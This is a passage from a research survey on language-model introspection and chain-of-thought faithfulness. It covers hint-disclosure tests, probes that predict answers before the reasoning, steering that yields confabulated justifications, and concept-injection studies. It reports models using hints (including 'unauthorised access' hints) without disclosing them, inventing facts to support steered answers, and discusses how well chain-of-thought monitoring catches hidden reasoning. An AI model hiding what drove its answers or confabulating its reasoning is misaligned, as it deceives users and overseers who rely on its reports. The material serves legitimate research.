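| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder, DeepSeek V3 | Near 0% | Near 0% | Too few detections | Too few detections |

The Claude models responded mainly to style, and Gemini 3 Flash to whether the text matched its preference. Both clues are in the text, so an outside reader who knew the model well could find them too. Wang and colleagues also sorted the reasons Opus 4.5 gave in 2,322 detections. It cited an odd structure in 59% and an unfamiliar voice in 48%. When the foreign text was in the reasoning, 97% of the explanations mentioned structure, mostly because the reply contained a visible marker for reasoning, which Opus rarely writes when answering a casual question. The reasons a model gives may not be its real ones, but the effect of rephrasing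 confirms that style made a difference.

The effect of preference is closer to hindsight bias. Only four models detected foreign text, and three of them were significantly more likely to mistake it for their own when it argued for something they already favoured, confusing what they would say with what they had said. If the same holds for facts, a model will be most likely to claim a planted answer as its own when it finds the answer convincing, as it usually does when the answer is correct.

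The wording of the question made a large difference. Opus 4.5 was less accurate when asked a plainer question that didn't mention insertion. When it could reason before replying, its balanced accuracy on foreign text in its reasoning rose from 72% to 96% in one comparison. The rates in the table are therefore closer to a minimum than to the best these models can do. But reasoning also gives a model more chance to inspect the text for clues, so the improvement doesn't show better access to an earlier state.

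Opus 4.5 sometimes went back to its usual preference while still claiming the foreign text as its own. This happened in 25% of cases with foreign text in its reasoning and 28% of those with a foreign earlier reply. In one conversation with a planted reply favouring open-plan offices, it chose a private nook, its usual preference, but called the planted reply "my first answer".

In realistic records of software work, GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. This resembles the way people claim to have foreseen an outcome when it flatters them, though good work may also look more like what the model would write. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. The testing software had accidentally added hidden formatting marks to GPT-5.2's messages. Removing the marks changed the attribution rates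 considerably, so some of the apparent recognition had come from them.

To remove such differences, Wang and colleagues had 14 models judge the same set of conversations, some with a reply replaced. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

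### Retrieval and reconstruction

To show that a report draws on an earlier state, a researcher has to change that state, leave the text alone, and see whether the report changes. Lindsey's injections and the cache swaps both did this, and the reports changed. This is good evidence that a model's report about its earlier output can depend on activations from before that output. Those activations may not amount to an intention, since they may only represent what the sentence or the request was about.

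The word-pair test and the detection rates for foreign text don't meet this standard. A model could do well on either by reading the transcript and reconstructing what it would probably have written. The influence of style, preference and success suggests that models often do something like this. Such reconstruction goes wrong in the same way as hindsight, because the model judges the past by what seems right now.

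All of these self-reports concerned what the model had written or was about to write, not whether it had known a fact or how confident it had been. Reports of prior knowledge and confidence could be tested because information flows only forward through the text. If the chemistry question comes before its solution in the user's message, the solution cannot have affected the activations at the end of the question, and the model could in principle consult them. If the solution comes first, no such activations exist. A model that retrieves its earlier state should therefore show a smaller hindsight shift when the question comes first, while one that reconstructs its report from the whole text is less likely to. The researcher would have to check separately that the order doesn't affect how well the model understands the message. Simple factual questions would be the best starting point. Moreno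 Cencerrado and colleagues' probe could not predict success on multi-step problems from the question alone, so on those problems the model may not have formed an early estimate that it could retrieve.

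## Whether the stated reasoning came before or after the answer

A user who doubts that a model would have solved the chemistry question unaided could ask it to show its working. The model might write several careful steps that end at the solution the user pasted in. Those steps wouldn't show that it could have solved the question alone, because it may have picked them to reach an answer it could already see.

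The same doubt applies to any chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because its answer may already be determined before it writes any of that reasoning.

### Planting an answer in the question

Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test in 2023. As Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes it, they nudged models towards particular answers, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The nudges changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Later studies mostly follow these steps:

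1. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The researcher asks it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, the researcher assumes that the hint caused the switch.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is

$$D = \frac{\text{switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

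*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) made the test well known. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. One hint told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that Claude disclosed this hint 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%.

More recent disclosure rates are higher, but the tests have also changed. Young gave 12 open models 498 questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, almost double its earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient, and that the model may have been updated.

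The rate also depends on the type of hint and on what counts as disclosure. In the table, the Claude judge decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The keyword method counted any passage with telltale words as disclosure and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Switches | Disclosed, Claude judge | Disclosed, keyword method |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
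| A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access has revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword method counted almost every chain of thought as acknowledging the professor, but the Claude judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion.

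The hint about an earlier conversation is the closest to a hindsight test, because it is a false statement about what the model said before. Models disclosed this hint least often, but this may be partly because some of them switched to the hinted answer by chance. Young also tried moving the target option to the top of the list, which gives the model almost no information, and models still switched to it 186 times. If about as many switches would have happened anyway under every hint, there was no influence to disclose in those cases. Excluding them would narrow the gap between hints, raising the disclosure rate from 35.5% to about 50% for the earlier conversation and from 79.4% to 84% for unauthorised access.

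Someone who reads only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. Reasoning models write their chain of thought in a separate block, which many users never open. A keyword search by Young found the hint in about 87.5% of these blocks but in 28.6% of the final answers. On the same data, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the block and the final answer differed over the hint in 55.4% of cases. Young describes the models as suppressing the acknowledgment, which is a strong word, since a short answer might leave it out along with most of the reasoning.

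Omitting a hint also doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that mentioning the hint may not help the model reach its answer, and that reasoning that omits the hint is often not purely an after-the-fact excuse. A hint might, for instance, sway several small judgments while each written step still contributes to the answer.

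### Hints that arrive in a document

Outside such tests, an answer often reaches a model in a document or search result without being marked as a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and added a clue to the user's views. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call (a request the model makes to an outside program). It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

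They tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. When an answer matched the user's views, they checked whether the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to those views. All 15 models stated this intention less often when the clue to the user's views came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often when they had to infer the views.

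Some of the gap may come from clues that had no effect. Each clue had two opposed versions, so a model that ignored the clue would still match it half the time. The actual match rates were 43% to 58%. If models paid less attention to tool results, more of those matches would be coincidences, and the model would have no influence to disclose.

Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer, but this didn't reliably help. They compared how often models followed a clue without saying so when it appeared in a tool result and when it appeared in the user's message. With the instructions, the gap between the two narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models acknowledged clues in the user's message less often.

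### Answers the model already holds

A model can also reason towards an answthat nobody has supplied. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small chat models four kinds of yes-or-no questions. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". They trained a linear probe on the model's activations at that final colon, before the model had written anything, to predict the answer it would eventually give, right or wrong.

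They also tested how much the models needed the reasoning. They compared accuracy with and without it. They then took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning, first with three dots, then with a lightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. The table averages the results over the five models:

| Question | Probe AUROC | Accuracy gained by reasoning | Answers changed by removing it | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
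|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | +1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.910 | +9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.748 | +9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

For the first two kinds of question, the probe was almost perfect and the reasoning made little difference to accuracy. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models had often committed to an answer, already encoded in their activations, before the reasoning began.

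However, the probe may have detected something simpler than a decision. If the activations represent how acceptable an action is, they will predict the answer to "Is this acceptable?" even if the model has not yet begun computing its reply. Cox and colleagues accept much of this, and think the probe picks up general concepts, such as "impossible", that are enough to determine the answer to a particular question.

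They used concept injection to test whether the direction the probe found affects the answer. On questions the model had answered correctly, they pushed its activations towards the wrong answer at every token it wrote. This changed answers more often than pushes of the same size in random directions, in every model and on every task. A large random push could still change about half the answers, the same share that guessing would change.

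GPT-5-mini then classified the reasoning that led to the wrong answers. The last column gives the counts in a random sample of 200:

| Class | Premises | Does the conclusion follow? | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | At least one false | Yes | 47 |
| Non-entailment | All true | No | 40 |
| Hallucination | At least one false | No | 108 |
| Sound reasoning (presumably a judging error) | All true | Yes | 5 |

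In one confabulation, the model supported its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. This resembles hindsight in people, who can give new weight to facts that fit the outcome. In a case of non-entailment, a model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then said it was implausible that limes were the cheapest.

These results show that a model can write a coherent argument for an answer that someone has pushed it towards. They are weaker evidence about ordinary reasoning. More than half of the sample was incoherent, so the injections often damaged the reasoning. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the injections continued through the final answer, and so may have made "yes" or "no" more likely without changing any earlier belief.

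The results also didn't carry over well to gpt-oss-20b, the only model in the study trained to reason at length. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect even there.

### Steering a decision to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success changing reasoning models' decisions. They studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool in response to a request. A linear probe predicted the eventual decision before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets of tasks.

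They then injected the difference between the average activations for "tool" and "no tool" decisions, or its opposite. The table shows how many of 100 decisions changed at the strongest setting:

| Model and task set | Tool call abandoned | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

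The range is therefore 11% to 79%, although the paper's abstract gives 7% as the lower end. Injecting a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to the pattern for tool calls.

In one case, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. Qwen normally replied that it could not play the song. Under injection, it noted the mismatch, reasoned that the tool must be what the user wanted, and set the volume to 100.

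Two judge models classified how the reasoning had changed. Across both tested models and both task sets, the judges agreed on 161 cases in which the injection had added a tool call. In 108 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts or intentions, and in another 48 it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. Of 88 cases in which the injection made a model abandon a tool call, the reasoning visibly wavered in 32, contained much longer deliberation in 29, and included invented support in only 4.

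The models often justified the change, but mainly when they had gone from declining to call a tool to calling one. In many of these cases, they had originally declined because no tool fitted or the user had left out necessary information, so there may have been no honest argument for calling one.

As in the work by Cox and colleagues, the injection continued while the model reasoned, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a decision made beforehand. Stopping the injection before the first word of reasoning would test this better.

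### Why an early answer does not make the reasoning idle

Suppose a probe can predict a model's answer before the reasoning starts. It's tempting to conclude that the reasoning is only for show. But reasoning is idle only if changing it would leave the answer alone. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$, this means

$$P(a \mid q, r) = P(a \mid q, r')$$

for any two pieces of reasoning $r$ and $r'$ that the model might have in front of it. A probe doesn't test this. A model that leans towards "yes" may usually write an argument for "yes" and then follow it. The probe would predict the answer well, even though the model would have answered "no" after a different argument.

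On the anachronism questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.996, yet reasoning edited to imply the opposite answer changed 68% of the answers. The models could answer without their reasoning but still used it when it was there. The probe also predicted answers well on the sports questions, but reasoning still raised accuracy by 9.4 points.

Early decisions can also change during the reasoning. In the tool experiment, the probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end a little over 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed some of the remaining decisions. Predictions also became less accurate early in the reasoning before recovering, which would be odd if the model had kept one decision throughout.

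*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studied a question on which the early answer is usually wrong. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car must be there. In 210 runs, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6. Letting the model reason at length hardly helped, although 9 of the 10 correct answers came from runs with long reasoning.

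Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to look for the answer just before Qwen stated it. When Jo asked whether Qwen was going to say "walk" or "drive", the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs where Qwen recommended walking. It also answered "walk" in 5 of the 6 runs it examined where Qwen recommended driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" 4 times in 23.

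Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. If so, the activations can contain an answer that the model doesn't end up giving. But the oracle may have been responding to the subject of the question, since the unrelated text wasn't about short trips. A better comparison would be a question about a car wash 30 kilometres away, where driving is the obvious answer. The oracle's results also depended on how the question to it was worded. When the activations it read included the answer itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases with the two-option question, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model was going to give.

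Only the early steps of a model's reasoning may affect its answer. Jo cites a 2026 study by Scalena and colleagues that found a sharp cutoff within chains of thought, after which further steps no longer affected the answer. Probes placed before and after that cutoff could both predict the answer, but for different reasons.

### Explaining a sum afterwards

An explanation requested after the model has answered cannot have contributed to the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway computed the approximate sum, and another computed the last digit, 5. Together they produced 95. When asked afterwards how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

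A reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation, since it describes a valid method and the answer is correct. The model probably learned to describe addition from text in which people explain it, while training on sums gave it a different way to add. A fresh copy that had never done this sum could have given the same explanation, which relies on general knowledge of how people add.

The question may also be ambiguous. People often use "How did you get that?" to mean "How does one get that?", and the schoolbook method is a good answer to the second question, though it is still a false account of how the model computed its answer.

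A model can leave out the cause of its answer even when that cause is written in its own reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers changed models' answers by inserting thoughts into their reasoning, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned those thoughts. Qwen3-235B disclosed extreme thoughts 17.9% of the time and plausible ones much more often. The inserted thoughts were in the text, unlike the pathways behind the sum, so a lack of access to its own activations can't explain why a model left them out.

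### When the reasoning has to do the work

One response to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* was that a model needs almost no reasoning to use the paper's hints. It can read "the answer is A" and choose A without writing anything down. But planning a complicated deception takes many steps, and a model that can't do them all in its activations has to write some of them out.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles, one of which gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase.

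METR first measured how often each model could work out a clue when it had to answer at once. If the model succeeded 1% of the time or less, METR counted the clue as requiring written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly hid both the steps and the clue.

This is strong evidence that the reasoning helped produce the answers, but weaker evidence that models report where their answers come from, because a run passed if it either showed the main steps or mentioned the clue. A model could pass by doing the sum correctly while claiming it had seen the numbers in a dream. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they did not do so reliably, even when the clue was complex. METR had also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which they often ignored otherwise.

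*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) ran a similar test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple hint put a wrong answer in the question's metadata. The complex hint gave a rule, such as numbering the letters from A = 0, adding X and D, and taking the remainder after dividing by 4. In that example, 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

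Dhoot compared how often models followed a hint to a wrong answer without disclosing it with how often they chose that answer when they had no hint. For simple hints, the first rate was higher by between 3 percentage points (gpt-oss-120b) and 38 points (GPT-5.5). For complex hints, it was higher by at most 5 points. Dhoot acknowledges that some of the drop may be because models ignore hints that take effort.

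A task that requires written reasoning from one model may not require it from another. Most of the models needed written reasoning for hints based on multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. These hints are easier than they look because they require only the remainder after dividing by 4, which depends on just the last two digits of each number. Models often disclosed a hint even when they could have used it without mentioning it. Dhoot suggests that this habit comes from training, so further training could remove it.

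In a 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed its use of hints 44% less often on a harder set of questions than on an easier one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 32% less often. This seems to contradict the argument that hard problems make reasoning more faithful, but only the questions were harder. The hints still took no effort to use, so a model that found a question difficult had more reason to rely on the hint without any greater need to write about it.

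When someone pastes the solution to a chemistry problem into a chat, the model can copy the answer and write working that leads to it, however hard the problem is. The problem's difficulty therefore doesn't make the working more trustworthy.

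## What shows that a report draws on an earlier internal state

Suppose a user pastes a chemistry question and its solution into a chat and asks the model, "How sure were you before I told you?" The model replies "About 60%", and fresh copies that see only the question get it right 60% of the time. The report is accurate, but the model may have arrived at it by judging how hard the question looks, which a chemistry teacher could do without knowing anything about the model's activations.

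### Four criteria

Lindsey sets out four conditions that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose two that largely overlap with them. Applied to the chemistry question, they come to this:

| Criterion | What it requires of "About 60%" | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The foresight estimate was about 60% | The estimate was 30% |
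| Causal dependence | If the earlier confidence had been lower, the report would have been lower | The model says 60% about every chemistry question |
| Privileged access | The report carries information about the model's confidence that the text alone does not provide | The model estimates how hard the question is for anyone |
| Representation of the state as its own | The model represents the 60% as its own earlier confidence | Leftover uncertainty makes low numbers more likely, and the model writes one |

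The third row combines two requirements. Lindsey excludes reports that a model could infer from its own earlier output, and Singh and colleagues exclude reports that it could infer from the input.

A report can correlate with an internal state without depending on it. For example, rare chemical names in a question may lower a model's confidence, so a report based on those names would rise and fall with the confidence. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this causal bypass. The researchers trained hundreds of models to report simple internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. After ordinary training on correct values, the models' reports relied on correlated signals. Artificially altering the internal signals and training on the altered values made the reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data.

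The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate, depend on the internal state and contain information missing from the text, but nothing in the rule would represent that state as its own. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that Claude meets this criterion.

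### Models that predict their own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by comparing how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. They trained a model to answer questions about its own replies, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first. If the first model relied only on those facts, the second should have predicted the first model's behaviour equally well.

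Models predicted their own behaviour more accurately than other models did. In one pairing, the first model predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the other model. In another, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%. More training data did not close the gap, because the outside model's accuracy levelled off at 35.2%. Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour with further training. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so the model was not just repeating facts it had learned about its old behaviour.

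The advantage disappeared when models had to predict long outputs or their own sycophancy. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may work by self-simulation, in which a model computes the reply it would give and then reads off the property in question. In a discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post about the paper, someone replying on behalf of the researchers accepts that this may be all that happens and says they don't claim the models are doing anything "very self-aware".

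Self-simulation would count as privileged access, since another model can't run the same computation. But it is a poor basis for a hindsight report, because the model would run the simulation when the user asks, with the solution already in its context, and the solution could change the result. A model might therefore predict its own behaviour better than any outsider and still overstate what it knew.

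### Detecting injected concepts

Concept injection tests causal dependence more directly. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so on half the trials, then asked whether they noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the rule about order, a model could have passed by writing "ocean" and then inferring the injection from its own output.

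Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also checked several ways in which the model could have succeeded without noticing anything:

- The patterns might make "yes" more likely in general. Injecting them during unrelated questions whose answer was no did not produce more yeses.
- The model might say yes only to get a chance to talk about the concept. When the prompt let it discuss any concept it liked after saying no, it still detected 18% of injections.
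- Any disturbance might have the same effect. Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model noticed them at all, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

Most trials still failed. In one, the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey, without explaining the experiment, asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

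The injection also continued while Claude replied, so the experiment is about a present state. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, moved it into the past. They injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a first message and a fixed reply, and the software cached the resulting activations. They then switched the injection off and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text was the same with and without the injection, so only the cached activations could reveal the difference. These are the probabilities of "yes":

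| What else the prompt contained | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| A document on how models could access their earlier states | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The document seems to have helped the model report something that was present even without it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as a model normally does only at the last layer. With an injection, the probability of "yes" became very high a few layers before the end, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. They suggest that training may have taught the model to deny having such abilities, but they did not test this.

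They also asked which of nine concepts they had injected. For an injected concept $X$ and a chosen concept $Y$, the mutual information is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice is zero if the two are unrelated, and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if the choice is always right. The best prompt reached 1.66 bits, which a general sense of disturbance could not produce. Under that prompt, the model's late layers identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread".

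This is the closest experiment to a hindsight report, because the state ends before the model is asked about it. However, while injection hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, it made "yes" up to 25.8 points more likely on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, this rise was larger than the rise on the question about injection. The document's effect also depends on the model, and in Llama 3.3 70B it lowered detection accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Moreover, the prompt that was best for identifying concepts left detection at chance, so the readings may show only that traces of the concept persisted, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept.

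### What the text can explain without introspection

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that comparing a model with a different model makes the test too easy. Two models differ in many ways, so a model's answers will naturally match its own behaviour better than the other model's, even without introspection. A fairer comparison uses a nearly identical model, such as one trained on the same data from another random starting point.

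They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature. For sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, the direct measure of a model's preference is

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measure came from asking the model questions such as which of two sentences was better English. If a model's answers draw on its own probabilities, they should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model.

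On the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed, the correlation between answers and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. After allowing for how similar the models were, a model's answers matched its own preferences slightly less well than those of other models. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result. The models mostly answered the grammar questions correctly, so misunderstanding the questions can't be the whole explanation for the weak match.

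However, the question of which sentence is better English is not about the model itself, which can answer from its knowledge of grammar without consulting its own probabilities, much as a person can say that a sentence is correct without considering whether they would write it. Song and colleagues also tested models without extra training, whereas Binder and colleagues trained theirs to make self-predictions. The two results are therefore compatible. No one has yet run the self-prediction experiment with a near-twin as the rival, so similarity could explain some of the 17-point advantage. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, which is another reason for caution.

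Singh and colleagues re-examined a study of what happens when a document contradicts a fact the model knows, for instance by giving Rome as the capital of France. That study used the model's activations to measure how strongly the model held each belief, sorted the strengths into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class from examples. In place of the model, they trained a simple classifier on two names, such as "France" and "Rome", as the model represents them before its first layer. The classifier received no other part of the prompt and no later activations.

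| Model and belief | Model's own predictions | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, the fact it knew | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, the document's claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, the fact it knew | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, the document's claim | 42% | 50% |

The classifier did at least as well in every case, perhaps because some names are more common than others. The models' scores are therefore no evidence of privileged access, although the models may not have relied on the same clues as the classifier. In another similar study, the models had to predict labels taken from their own activations. When Singh and colleagues made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the most common label.

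Text can't explain the injection results in the same way, because injection doesn't change the text. Singh and colleagues tested what the models were detecting by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. On the original task, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected a fair number of injections with few false alarms, as Claude had. But they also classified many of the "obsessed" prompts as injections. When they were given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may have noticed only that something was odd.

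One reply, from Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, is that noticing an internal anomaly is a form of introspection if the report depends on the anomaly and is more than a direct translation of it into words. Another, which Singh and colleagues themselves concede, is that a model could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. Both are fair defences of the word "introspection", but they don't help much with hindsight, where the user wants to know how confident the model was before the solution appeared. A model that can't tell an internal change from an unusual prompt may not be able to tell its earlier confidence from the effect of the solution.

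### Immediate, delayed and text-masked reports

Confidence is a more ordinary state than an injected thought, and there is some evidence that models store it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model forms a representation of its confidence while it writes an answer, before anyone asks for a rating, and retrieves it when asked. This representation contains information that the probabilities of the answer's tokens don't. An accurate hindsight report could in principle draw on it.

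However, asking may interfere with the report. *Don't Ask* (2026) had models rate their own emotional states as numbers and compared the ratings with probes. Changing the activations changed the ratings as expected, so the ratings depended causally on the activations. But the question altered the models' emotional states, and the ratings mostly followed the altered states. A rating was also often more closely related to the probe for a different emotion than to the probe for the emotion being rated. If confidence works the same way, a model asked how sure it was may report how sure it is after the question.

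Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, separates these possibilities by changing when the model reports and what it can see:

| Report | When the model reports | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Right after the intervention, before it writes anything | The task |
| Delayed | After it completes the task | The task and its own answer |
| Delayed and text-masked | After it completes the task | Neither the task nor its answer |

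If a model reports an intervention only when it can reread its answer, it is probably inferring the intervention from the answer. If it fails only after a delay, the information may have been available and then lost. In a hindsight test, masking by deleting text normally also deletes the activations computed from it, so a model could fail simply because there was nothing left to report.

Ferrara compared the reports with three controls: sham runs in which nothing changed, runs with random changes meant to disrupt the output as much as the real intervention did, and guesses about what had happened from an observer who saw only the visible text.

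In more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, no model reported the interventions better than chance. Across 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs, the AUROC was 0.5007, and a statistical test showed that any advantage over guessing was below 0.0015. The method could detect success, because a model trained to make such reports classified all 100 interventions and all 100 sham runs correctly. Linear probes also detected the intervention in two models, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the information was available to report.

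Qwen2.5-7B's yes-or-no answer never varied, but the confidence attached to it was lower after a real intervention (AUROC 0.647). A test that records only the words of the answer could miss this difference in confidence.

Prompting may explain part of the apparent conflict with the positive results, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found almost nothing when they asked a plain question. Ferrara's models were also smaller than theirs. Among the controls, matching the random changes for disruption worked properly in only one model, and the text-only observer was the weakest of the kinds Ferrara considered.

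### How a report forms inside the model

Three studies from autumn 2026 followed the route from an internal state to a report. In the test by Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, a model read nine sentences, one of them under injection, and had to say which one the researchers had altered. Guessing is right 11.1% of the time. They tested OLMo 3 32B at several stages of its training:

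| Stage of training | Linear probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

A probe could read off which sentence had been altered long before the model could report it. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even before training, when the weights were random. Finding the altered sentence may therefore take only a simple readout, so success doesn't show that a model can inspect its computation more broadly. The comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model had no examples. The result also depends on the layer where the injection happens, since moving it from the first to the seventh lowered the finished model's score from 89.6% to 37.7%.

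Zou and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that turn information about its internal state into a report. They injected a concept at one of ten positions, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, three models found the right one 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Two small groups of attention heads, which carry information between tokens, were mainly responsible for these reports. The gate heads affected whether the model reported a change at all, and the router heads affected which position it named.

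To confirm this, the researchers set the gate heads to their outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads to their outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router's position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's position in 3% to 5%. Setting the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads had the location. This could explain how a model can hold information that it doesn't report. However, the test used the 300 concepts that each model located best, and Llama 3.1 8B often reported a change when there was none. With shuffled digits as labels, it correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time.

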